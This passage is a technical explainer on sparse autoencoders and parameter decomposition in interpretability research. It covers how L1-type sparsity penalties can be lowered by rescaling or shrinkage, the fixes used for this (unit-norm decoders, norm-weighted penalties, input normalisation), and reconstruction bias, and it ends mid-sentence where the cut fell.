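# How sparsity and simplicity penalties in interpretability are lowered by rescaling instead of simplifying

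## Sparse and simple decompositions, and the penalties used to find them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Its methods usually start by breaking the network into parts that a person can study one at a time. Some methods break up the activations, which are the numbers the network's layers produce on a given input. Others break up the weights, which are the fixed numbers the network learned in training. Both can be split in endless ways, so researchers look for a decomposition in which few parts are in use at once and each part is simple.

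Interpretability methods find sparse and simple decompositions by training with a penalty that goes up when a decomposition uses too many parts or parts that are too complicated. Penalties based on counts do not work with the standard training algorithm, so most methods penalize size instead, but size can shrink while the count stays the same.

### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations. Neurons would be the natural unit of analysis if each one stood for one recognisable property of the input. Some do, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, so an analyst can infer very little from the fact that one is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also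 cites a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

One likely cause is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses the word for a representation that holds more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is, roughly, a property of the input that has its own direction in activation space. Only n directions can be exactly at right angles to each other in an n-dimensional space, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use the extra directions, but this causes some interference, because when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, i.e. absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

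Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. No choice of two axes gives each of those five features its own neuron. It is less clear how far the result applies to large networks, as Elhage and colleagues say.

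### Sparse autoencoders

If a network keeps its features in superposition, an analyst has to recover them from the activation vector. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a one-layer network that learns to reconstruct a model's activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input by passing it through a narrow middle layer. An SAE's middle layer can be wider than its input, but only a few of its units may be non-zero at a time, as the primer in *Position* (2025) explains. Each unit is called a latent. It has an activation, which is how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it writes.

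Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An activation vector x passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

f(x) = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

The matrix E computes a score for every latent, and b and c are learned offsets. The ReLU function replaces negative scores with zero, so a latent is completely off unless its score is positive. The columns of D are the decoder vectors. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus the offset c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activation vectors:

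‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, a coefficient λ times the sum of the activations. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. SAE designers normally also hold every decoder vector at length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, without changing the reconstruction.

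Sparsity makes the problem solvable. With more latents than dimensions, many combinations of decoder vectors rebuild the same x equally well, so a further criterion is needed to choose one. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the relevant result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals from few measurements. Under suitable conditions, a signal with N entries, at most K of them non-zero, can be recovered from on the order of K log(N/K) measurements. They also prove that the one-step encoder of an SAE cannot always achieve this recovery. Sparse coding, an older technique, minimises the same kind of loss but solves a new optimisation problem for every input, which makes it more accurate than an SAE but slower.

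SAEs have found features that are not visible in individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. One latent fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it fires most strongly. They found only one neuron with any Arabic text among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron that correlates best with the latent fires on a mixture of non-English languages. They chose this latent partly because it was easy to check, so it shows what an SAE can find but is not a typical case.

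There is also evidence that neurons are better units than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that account for a behaviour, for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of MLP layers, after a final matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons before that mixing, along with a better method of scoring each unit's influence. About 200 neurons then accounted for the behaviour almost perfectly, which put neurons on a par with SAE latents. This weakens the case against neurons, but it doesn't establish what each neuron means, because a small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons.

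### Counts, sizes and gradients

SAE researchers want a low L0, which is the number of non-zero entries in a vector. For an SAE, L0 is the number of latents active on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. L1 is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The vector (3, 0, 1) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 4.

Both belong to one family. Raise the absolute value of each entry to a power p and add up the results. With p = 1 the sum is L1. As p falls towards zero, every non-zero entry contributes an amount closer and closer to 1, and the sum approaches L0. The Lp norm is strictly the p-th root of this sum, but interpretability researchers often use the sum itself as the penalty. (For p below 1 it is not a true norm in the mathematical sense, though the name has stuck.)

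L0 cannot serve as the penalty because networks learn by gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and takes a small step downhill. L0 has no useful slope. Lowering an activation from 2 to 1.99 doesn't change the count, so the slope there is zero, and at zero itself the count jumps, so the slope is undefined. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train SAEs with L1 and use L0 to evaluate them afterward.

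L1 works as a stand-in because its slope is the same for every positive activation, however small, so gradient descent can push latents that contribute little to the reconstruction all the way to zero. The same slope applies to latents that should stay on. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the L1 penalty encourages sparsity but also reduces the remaining activations, an effect known as shrinkage. They list several newer designs that choose the active latents in other ways.

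### Parameter decomposition

An SAE describes what a network represents, but not how the weights compute it. Parameter decomposition addresses this by splitting the weights themselves into components. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced an early version of the method with three aims. The components should be faithful, meaning that they add up to the network's actual weights; minimal, meaning that as few as possible are used on any given input; and simple, meaning that each involves as little computational machinery as possible. All three are necessary. Without simplicity, for example, the whole network would qualify as a single component, and the decomposition would be uninformative.

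Braun and colleagues tested their method on toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has since decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into about 10,000 live components, of which the model uses about 205 on average at each position in a text. The computation required is still an obstacle for larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces it by recovering only the components that process chosen inputs, and applies this approach to a 12-block transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

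Training for simplicity requires a numerical measure of it, and researchers usually use rank. A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind that does anything, takes the input's component along one direction and multiplies a fixed output vector by it. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. The singular value decomposition is a standard way to find such a sum, in which the input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. Each rank-one piece has a singular value, which gives its strength. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values.

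Rank is therefore the L0 of the singular values, and gradient descent cannot minimize it directly for the same reason it cannot minimize L0. Braun and colleagues instead penalize the size of the singular values with the Schatten-p norm, which stands in for rank as L1 stands in for the number of active latents.

### Description length

SAEs and parameter decomposition share a justification for preferring few and simple parts. The minimum description length principle holds that the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to communicate. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to SAEs by imagining that someone sends activation vectors to a friend who has a copy of the decoder. For each vector, the sender only has to list the active latents and their activations. Naming one latent out of M takes log₂ M bits, and stating its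 activation takes some fixed number of bits B. The message therefore needs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ M) bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues work this out for an SAE on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The SAE has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. At 7 bits per activation, the message takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the model's 768 raw activations at the same precision. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is ever active. Its message takes about 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 because they multiply the two costs that their formula adds. The SAE still has the shortest message, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

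Braun and colleagues derive a similar formula for weights. With C components in total, and α bits to state how strongly the network uses a rank-one piece, the cost of describing one input is

log₂ C × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of the active components).

The first term corresponds to minimality and the second to simplicity. The formula also determines when two pieces should form one component. Two rank-one pieces that always act together require 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate components, but only log₂ C + 2α bits as one rank-two component, because a single name then identifies both.

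Description length is better established as a reason to seek sparse decompositions than as a test of their quality. Bricken and colleagues hoped to use total information to choose between SAEs, but found that it did not generally correspond to how interpretable or sparse the results were. Some runs with hundreds of active latents scored better than sparser ones because they reconstructed the activations more accurately. Researchers still use description length to compare methods on equal terms. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), for instance, examines dictionaries whose entries activate in blocks, and reports the shortest descriptions for blocks of two to four dimensions.

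### The same count at a lower penalty

Both formulas contain counts (active latents, active components, ranks) rather than an L1 norm or a sum of singular values. At a fixed precision, encoding a latent takes the same number of bits whether its activation is 2 or 1.

Suppose two latents are active on an input, each with activation 2, and further training reduces both activations to 1. L0 stays at 2, but L1 drops from 4 to 2, so the penalty halves. A smaller p makes the proportional drop smaller but doesn't eliminate it. At p = ½, the sum of powers drops from about 2.83 to 2. Similarly, if a matrix's two nonzero singular values both fall from 2 to 1, its rank stays at two but the sum of its singular values halves.

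A size penalty can therefore fall while the count it stands in for stays the same. The lower penalty counts as an improvement in training, although the same two latents are active and the description is no shorter. The effect on the reconstruction depends on whether something else in the decomposition can grow to compensate for the smaller numbers.

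## Rescaling that lowers the penalty and changes nothing else

An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by shrinking its activations and growing its decoder vectors to compensate. This leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged. The problem is older than SAEs, and the standard fixes work, but they are not all equivalent. Weight decay, for example, changes the form of the penalty. The usual fixes also leave the penalty coefficient λ dependent on the scale of the inputs.

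### Why the penalty can fall to almost nothing

Let eᵢ be the row of the encoder matrix that belongs to latent i, bᵢ its offset and dᵢ its decoder vector. The latent's activation is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ),

and it adds the vector fᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. Now take any number a greater than 1, divide eᵢ and bᵢ by a, and multiply dᵢ by a. Dividing the input of a ReLU by a positive number divides its output by the same number, so the activation becomes fᵢ/a on every input. The latent's contribution is now

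(fᵢ/a)(a dᵢ) = fᵢdᵢ,

which is the same as before, so the reconstruction hasn't changed. L0 hasn't changed either, because fᵢ/a is zero exactly when fᵢ is zero. Only the L1 term is different, having gone from λfᵢ to λfᵢ/a.

Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of length 1, with λ set to 1. Its contribution has length 2 and its penalty is 2. Dividing the activation by 100 and multiplying the decoder vector by 100 leaves the contribution unchanged but lowers the penalty to 0.02. A factor of 10,000 would lower it to 0.0002, and a larger factor would always lower it further. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes this as a failure of invariance, because L1 assigns different penalties to SAEs that do the same thing.

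If every latent rescales this way, the penalty almost vanishes and the loss approaches the reconstruction error alone. The lowest value the loss can approach is the same for every λ, so the penalty no longer favors sparse solutions. Gradient descent can easily move toward this limit because the loss falls steadily as a increases. How far a real training run would go depends on its length and learning rate, so a given λ would not have a consistent effect.

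The same problem affects every penalty that is homogeneous in the activations, meaning that dividing all the activations by a divides the penalty by aᵏ for some fixed positive k. For L1, k is 1. For the sum of p-th powers, k is p, so with p = ½ the rescaling above lowers the penalty from about 1.41 to 0.14. The penalty falls more slowly when p is small, but it still falls. L0 corresponds to k = 0, which is why rescaling can't lower it. Some penalties that aren't homogeneous have the same weakness, such as log(1 + f²), which also falls smoothly to zero as the activation f does.

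### Remedies from sparse coding

Sparse coding can be rescaled in the same way, because it also writes its input as a sum of dictionary entries multiplied by coefficients. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained 192 dictionary entries on 16-by-16-pixel patches of nature photographs. They tested whether searching for sparse codes would produce the localised, oriented patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to, and it did. They tried three penalties (|x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²)), all of which can be lowered by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the dictionary entries to match. During training, they adjusted the length of each entry so that every coefficient kept the same variance. If a coefficient starts to shrink, its entry gets shorter, and the coefficient has to grow back to keep the reconstruction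 accurate.

It later became more common to fix the length of the entries. Larochelle's lecture slides *Sparse coding* (2012) constrain each entry to length one to rule out this kind of rescaling. Some versions only require a length of at most one, which is enough because the penalty pushes every entry in use up to the limit. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) states the rule as an upper limit but rescales every entry to exactly length one after each update. It gives a different reason for the rule, which is to stop a few entries with large weights from dominating the reconstruction.

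K-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, needs no separate normalisation step. It updates one entry at a time by finding the best rank-one approximation to the error left by the other entries, and the singular value decomposition it uses for this always gives the new entry a length of one. When K-SVD limits the number of nonzero coefficients directly, longer entries wouldn't lower any penalty, and the unit length only determines which of many equivalent dictionaries the algorithm returns.

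### Holding decoder vectors at length one

Bricken and colleagues applied the same unit-norm constraint to SAEs. When a decoder vector has length one, the length of the latent's contribution equals its activation, so shrinking the activation always shrinks the contribution.

The constraint takes some care to enforce. Their first version simply reset every decoder vector to length one after each training step. This interferes with Adam, the optimiser, which bases each step on running averages of past gradients. Part of each gradient points along the decoder vector and would only change its length. The reset undoes that part of the step, but Adam's averages still include it. Bricken and colleagues therefore removed it before each step, replacing the gradient g for a unit vector d with

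g − (g · d)d.

They report a small but real reduction in total loss.

The part they removed doesn't average out over training. An L1 penalty keeps activations slightly below the values that would reconstruct the input best, so a longer decoder vector would reduce the error. If fᵢ minimises the loss on some input, the remaining error has a component of exactly λ/2 along dᵢ, and lengthening dᵢ lowers the squared error at a rate of λfᵢ. Training therefore constantly pushes the decoder vector of every latent in use to grow longer, which is how rescaling that lowers only the penalty would begin.

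The reset is still needed after the parallel part of the gradient is removed. A step at right angles to a unit vector lengthens it slightly (a step of 0.1 gives a length of about 1.005), and Adam scales each coordinate separately, so its steps aren't exactly at right angles. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), which trains one SAE per attention head, instead builds the constraint into the SAE by dividing each decoder vector by its own length whenever the SAE uses it. The stored vector's length then has no effect on the output (unless it is close to zero), and the gradient has no parallel part to remove.

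Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the looser rule of "at most one" can also help separate productive SAE latents from unproductive ones, since only the unproductive ones should end up with a length below one. They kept the exact rule for simplicity and expected no systematic difference in performance.

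### Weighting activations by decoder length

The alternative is to let decoder vectors have any length and change the penalty. Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of research notes from Anthropic, multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector:

λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

Rescaling divides fᵢ by a and multiplies ‖dᵢ‖ by a, so the product stays the same. In the numerical example, an activation of 0.02 with a decoder vector of length 100 adds 2 to the penalty, as the original latent did.

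This penalty has the same optimum as plain L1 with the unit-norm constraint. Dividing each dᵢ by its length and multiplying eᵢ and bᵢ by that length turns any SAE with free decoder lengths into a unit-norm SAE with the same reconstructions and active latents. The new activations are fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, so the plain L1 penalty of the new SAE equals the weighted penalty of the original. Conversely, a unit-norm SAE is an SAE with free lengths that all equal one, so the two penalties agree on it. Each setup can therefore reach any loss the other can. Olah and colleagues use this conversion after training because unit-length decoder vectors simplify their analysis code.

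The decoder lengths at the start of training don't change the optimum, but they can still affect the result by changing the path training takes. The output depends on the decoder's direction and on the encoder row multiplied by the decoder length. Under plain gradient descent, a latent whose decoder vector has length n changes this rescaled encoder row n² times as fast as a unit-norm latent would, and turns its decoder direction n² times as slowly. With Adam, whose steps depend much less on the size of the gradient, both factors are closer to n. Olah and colleagues start the lengths somewhere between 0.05 and 1, and describe the choice as unprincipled.

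Olah and colleagues considered the new penalty their most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. With large dictionaries, the older setup often had higher losses, many dead latents (ones that have stopped firing) and many nearly identical latents. In the new setup, fewer than 1% of latents are dead at the end of training, without resampling, the earlier practice of restarting dead latents partway through. However, the new setup also has a different initialisation and learning-rate schedule, and they did not test every change separately.

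In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues applied the weighted penalty to Gated SAEs, which use separate computations for which latents fire and how strongly, and found that these no longer needed resampling either. This offers some support for weighting, but they also changed how the decoder learns, so it isn't a clean test of the penalty. The case for weighting over the unit-norm constraint is therefore practical, and the evidence for it comes from changes made together.

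### What weight decay does instead

Weight decay, a common default in neural network training, in its simplest form adds a term to the loss proportional to the squares of the weights. If the decoder has weight decay and no other limit on its length, rescaling eventually stops, but the penalty is no longer L1.

Let C be the average length of a latent's contribution over the training data, and n the length of its decoder vector. If the contribution stays the same, the average activation is C/n. With a decay coefficient μ, the latent's total cost is

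λC/n + μn².

A longer decoder vector lowers the first term and raises the second. The slope with respect to n is −λC/n² + 2μn, which is zero when

n³ = λC/(2μ).

At that length the first term is twice the second, so the total is 3μn², or

3 μ^(1/3) (λC/2)^(2/3).

The penalty is therefore proportional to C to the power 2/3. It can no longer fall to zero while the latent is in use, but it doesn't rise in proportion to C as an L1 penalty would. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.001, the formulas give the following values.

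| Average contribution C | Best decoder length n | Total cost | Penalty per unit of contribution (λ/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 20 | 1.2 | 0.05 |

Since C is an average over the whole dataset, it depends on how often a latent fires as well as how strongly. A latent that contributes 2 on every token has a C of 2, while one that contributes 2 on one token in a thousand has a C of 0.002. Each time the rare latent fires, it incurs ten times the penalty for the same contribution. Weight decay therefore favours latents that are already in heavy use over rare ones, and rare latents, such as the one for Arabic script, are among the more useful latents that SAEs find. This assumes that training reaches the best length for each latent, which it might not do if the lengths change slowly.

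The literature review in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites Grandvalet's 1998 proof that reparameterisation with weight decay acts as an L1 penalty in linear models. It adds that methods extending this result to Lp penalties become computationally unstable. A penalty with a power of 2/3 is one of these Lp penalties, which is another reason not to rely on weight decay as the fix.

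Weight decay on the encoder alone makes things worse, because rescaling that shrinks the encoder weights lowers both the sparsity penalty and the decay term. When the sparsity penalty is weighted by decoder norm, decay on the decoder alone allows rescaling in the opposite direction. The decoder vectors shrink, the encoder weights grow to match, and the decay term falls while everything else stays the same. Olah and colleagues train without weight decay.

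When decoder vectors are constrained to unit norm, weight decay on the decoder has no effect, because the sum of the squared decoder weights always equals the number of latents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) point this out in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They add an L2 penalty (the sum of squares) to both the encoder and the decoder, but with unit-norm decoder vectors it affects only the encoder. Rescaling can't get around this penalty, because the decoder vectors can't lengthen to make up for smaller encoder weights.

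Jedryszek and Crook tested this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number k of latents on each input and have no L1 penalty. With the penalty they tested, the share of live latents that reappeared across three random starts rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also made most latents permanently inactive, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 alive at k = 40. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train a smaller SAE without the penalty to check.

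They also measured steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations to change the text it writes. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but this only counts latents for which an automated method produced a valid explanation. The method did so for all 300 sampled latents without the penalty, but for only 185 of 300 with it. If the other 115 counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 8%, and most of the improvement would disappear.

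### The scale of the inputs

Once rescaling is no longer possible, λ does control sparsity, but the right value depends on the size of the input vectors. Suppose that every input becomes s times larger. A unit-norm SAE can match this by making its activations and its offset c s times larger, with the same decoder vectors. The squared error then grows by s² and the penalty only by s:

s²‖x − x̂‖² + λs Σ fᵢ = s² (‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/s) Σ fᵢ).

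Training on inputs ten times larger with λ = 5 is equivalent to training on the original inputs with λ = 0.5. Activation vectors differ in length between models and between layers of the same model, so the same λ penalises some much less than others.

Papers also define the error differently. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector, while Olah and colleagues sum it. For a 512-dimensional activation vector, a λ in the first convention is equivalent to a λ 512 times larger in the second, so values from papers with different conventions have to be converted before they can be compared.

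The usual fix is to normalise the inputs. Olshausen and Field had already set their coefficient relative to the standard deviation of their images. Olah and colleagues multiply the whole dataset by one constant so that the vectors' average length is √n, where n is the number of dimensions. They suggest λ = 5 as a default at this scale. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also normalise their data, and report that the default settings for their SAE design then transfer quite reliably to other models and layers.

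Normalising removes the effect of units, but the same λ can still give quite different levels of sparsity because some activations need more latents than others. With λ = 5 and 131,072 latents, Olah and colleagues found an average L0 of about 39 on the MLP layer of a one-layer model and 70 on an MLP layer of a four-layer model. On the four-layer model's residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers, L0 was about 33. Scaling a whole dataset by a single constant also leaves some vectors longer than others. For a vector three times as long as the average, the penalty has a third of its usual weight relative to the error.

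Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead normalised the loss for some of the standard SAEs they compared with Gated SAEs. They divided the squared error by the average squared length of the inputs so that settings would transfer better, and saw no noticeable difference in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Dividing only the error reverses the dependence on scale, because the error term no longer changes with s while the penalty still grows with it. Also dividing the penalty by the root-mean-square length of the inputs would remove the dependence.

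Normalized SAEs limit the activations by passing each one through the tanh function, which keeps it below 1, and let decoder vectors have any length. Since tanh barely changes small numbers, the model could still lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. To prevent this, normalized SAEs add random noise to each latent before the activation function. A tiny activation with a very long decoder vector then gives a poor reconstruction, because noise of 0.1 multiplied by a decoder length of 100 is an error of 10. When the inputs are scaled up by s, the squared error grows by a factor of s² but the penalty doesn't grow, because the activations are bounded, so λ has to grow with the square of the input length. The noise also favours activations close to 0 or 1, which makes it harder for one latent to represent different strengths of the same feature.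 The dictionary may therefore need several entries that point the same way and differ only in length.

### The lowest penalty for an accurate reconstruction

With the unit-norm constraint in place, the penalty can't fall to zero unless the reconstruction changes. The length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths, so for unit-length decoder vectors

Σ fᵢ ≥ ‖x̂ − c‖.

If the distance between the reconstruction and the offset c stays fixed, the sum of the activations fᵢ can't be smaller than that distance. The same bound holds for the weighted penalty, with fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ in place of fᵢ.

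An SAE can still get closer to this limit by using different latents. Two contributions of length 3 and 4 at right angles have a penalty of 7, while a single latent pointing along their sum would have a penalty of 5 and give the same reconstruction. That change lowers the number of active latents as well as the total length of their contributions. If the active latents and their directions stay the same, and none of those directions is a linear combination of the others, any change in the activations changes the reconstruction.

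The remaining way to lower the penalty by size alone is therefore real shrinkage, where training makes activations smaller at some loss of accuracy. In the simplest case, given by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a single unit-norm latent with activation f should reconstruct the value 1. With λ = 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½, so the SAE reconstructs half the correct value. Weighting the penalty by decoder norm gives the same result, and Olah and colleagues still list shrinkage as something they hope to improve.

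## Shrinkage: giving up accuracy for a smaller penalty

Shrinkage, which some researchers call feature suppression, occurs when training underestimates magnitudes because it accepts a less accurate reconstruction in exchange for a smaller penalty. It therefore differs from rescaling that lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction, and constraints on decoder length don't prevent it.

### A single latent

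Suppose that one unit-norm latent should reconstruct the value g, and that its activation is f. The loss is

(f − g)² + λf.

Its slope with respect to f is 2(f − g) + λ, which is zero when

f = g − λ/2.

With λ = 1 and g = 1, this is the activation of ½ from the earlier example. Compared with a perfect reconstruction, the squared error rises from 0 to ¼ and the penalty falls from 1 to ½, so the loss falls from 1 to ¾. L0 is 1 in both cases. An SAE can easily learn this reduction by lowering the latent's encoder offset by λ/2.

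A smaller λ reduces the shrinkage but doesn't remove it. If the reconstruction is perfect, reducing f by a small amount ε adds ε² to the error and lowers the penalty by λε, so the loss falls whenever ε is less than λ.

If g is less than λ/2, the best activation is zero, and turning off these weak latents is the useful effect of the penalty. But the same λ also determines how much the remaining latents shrink. A penalty strong enough to remove latents weaker than ½ also subtracts ½ from every latent that stays on, and this subtraction doesn't make the result any sparser.

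Because the reduction is a constant amount, weak latents lose a larger share of their activation. With λ = 1, a true value of 10 becomes 9.5, a loss of 5%, while a true value of 1 loses half. Ratios change too. Values of 2 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, which raises their ratio from 2 to 3. Bal (2026) warns in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* that this affects any analysis that ranks features by activation, sets a threshold on activations or compares them across inputs.

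The result comes from the Lasso, a linear regression method that Robert Tibshirani published in 1996. It puts an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Selection means setting some coefficients to zero, and shrinkage means reducing the size of the others.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) works out the same case for an SAE, with a feature that is present with some probability and absent otherwise. The reduction doesn't depend on that probability, so rare and common features lose the same amount in this simple case. The paper's loss averages the squared error over the d entries of the activation vector, which makes the reduction λd/2 instead of λ/2. With the paper's settings for Pythia-70m (λ = 0.002 and d = 512), the formula gives a reduction of about 0.51.

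### Latents that overlap

Active latents are rarely at exactly right angles, so lowering one activation changes the best value for the others. Take a fixed set of active latents whose decoder vectors are linearly independent, and put those vectors in the columns of a matrix D. Let g now be the list of activations that reconstructs the input best, and f the list that minimises the loss with the penalty included. The penalised solution satisfies

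2G(f − g) + λ**1** = 0,

where **1** is a vector of ones and G = DᵀD is the Gram matrix, which contains the cosine between each pair of unit-length decoder vectors. Solving for f gives

f = g − (λ/2) G⁻¹**1**,

as long as every activation stays positive. For latents at right angles, G is the identity matrix and each latent loses λ/2 as before. For two latents whose decoder vectors have a cosine of ρ, each loses

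λ / (2(1 + ρ)).

The following values are for λ = 1 and two latents that should each have an activation of 2.

| Cosine ρ | Reduction in each activation | Activation after shrinkage | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Latents that point partly in opposite directions shrink more because their contributions partly cancel. Lowering both activations by δ changes the reconstruction by δ(d₁ + d₂). The vector d₁ + d₂ has length of about 1.73 when ρ = 0.5 but only 1 when ρ = −0.5, so the same decrease in penalty reduces accuracy less. As ρ approaches −1, the shrinkage would grow without limit, but in practice one of the two latents reaches zero first.

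With three or more latents, an individual activation can come out too large on a particular input, although the sum of the activations always falls. Suppose one latent's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.6 with each of two others, which are at right angles to each other. With λ = 1, the activations of those two latents each fall by about 0.71, while the first latent's activation rises by about 0.36 because it can replace part of both at a lower total penalty.

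A better encoder would not remove shrinkage, because the formula already describes the best activations for each input, which an SAE's one-step encoder can only approximate. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses sparse coding instead of an encoder and still has to correct for shrinkage. After finding which dictionary entries are active, it refits their coefficients without the penalty before using them to update the dictionary. Otherwise the update would underestimate what those entries contribute.

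### Regression dilution

Activations can also be too small because the encoder is noisy. Suppose that an encoder reads g + n instead of g, where n is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If A is the average of g² over the data, the multiple of this noisy reading that reconstructs g most accurately is

A / (A + σ²).

If the noise variance is a quarter of A, for example, the best multiplier is 0.8. Statisticians call this shrinkage regression dilution or attenuation bias. It happens even without a sparsity penalty, because a larger multiplier would amplify the noise along with the signal.

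Wright and Sharkey suggest that regression dilution mostly affects rare features. Much of the noise in an encoder is interference from other features, and the rarer a feature is, the more likely it is that interference caused any given activation. The formula gives a rough size for the effect. If a feature has strength 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 elsewhere, A equals p. With a noise variance of 0.01, the best multiplier is about 0.91 for a feature on one token in ten but only 0.09 for a feature on one in a thousand. A real SAE should do much better on rare features, since its ReLU and encoder offset can cut off most of the small noisy readings. The calculation still shows why dilution can depend on frequency even though the L1 reduction for a single latent does not.

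*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) studies the same bias in regression with many inputs. Adding inputs that carry the same signal can reduce the bias, because their independent noise would have to line up to produce it. An SAE encoder also reads each feature from many coordinates, but this may not help as much against interference, because another feature shifts many coordinates together.

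### Reconstructions that are short but unbiased

The most direct way to look for shrinkage is to compare the length of each reconstruction with the length of its input. Wright and Sharkey did this for SAEs on Pythia-70m, before fine-tuning the SAEs to correct shrinkage. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 0.84 to 0.89 times as long as their inputs. But a reconstruction can be shorter than its input without any shrinkage.

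Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the SAE has a latent only for the first direction. Its best reconstruction is (3, 0), which has length 3, while the input has length 5. The ratio is 0.6 because the SAE is missing a feature. The one activation is exactly right, and increasing it would only add error.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the general rule that, for an unbiased SAE, the mean squared length of the reconstructions equals the mean squared length of the inputs minus the mean squared error. If that error is 20% of the inputs' mean squared length, the root-mean-square length of the reconstructions will be about 0.89 times that of the inputs, even without shrinkage. We therefore can't tell from the Pythia-70m ratios alone how much of the difference is shrinkage.

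To separate the two effects, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the relative reconstruction bias γ, the number by which reconstructions should be divided to minimise squared error. A value below 1 means that making every reconstruction longer would improve accuracy. Writing "avg" for an average over the data, the quantity to minimise is

avg ‖x̂/γ − x‖² = avg ‖x̂‖²/γ² − 2 avg(x̂ · x)/γ + avg ‖x‖².

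This is a quadratic in 1/γ, and its lowest point is at

γ = avg ‖x̂‖² / avg(x̂ · x).

In the example, the reconstruction (3, 0) has γ = 9/9 = 1, as it should. If a penalty shrinks it to (2.5, 0), γ becomes 6.25/7.5, or about 0.83, which is the share of the correct activation that remains. The same number follows from three quantities that are easy to track during training:

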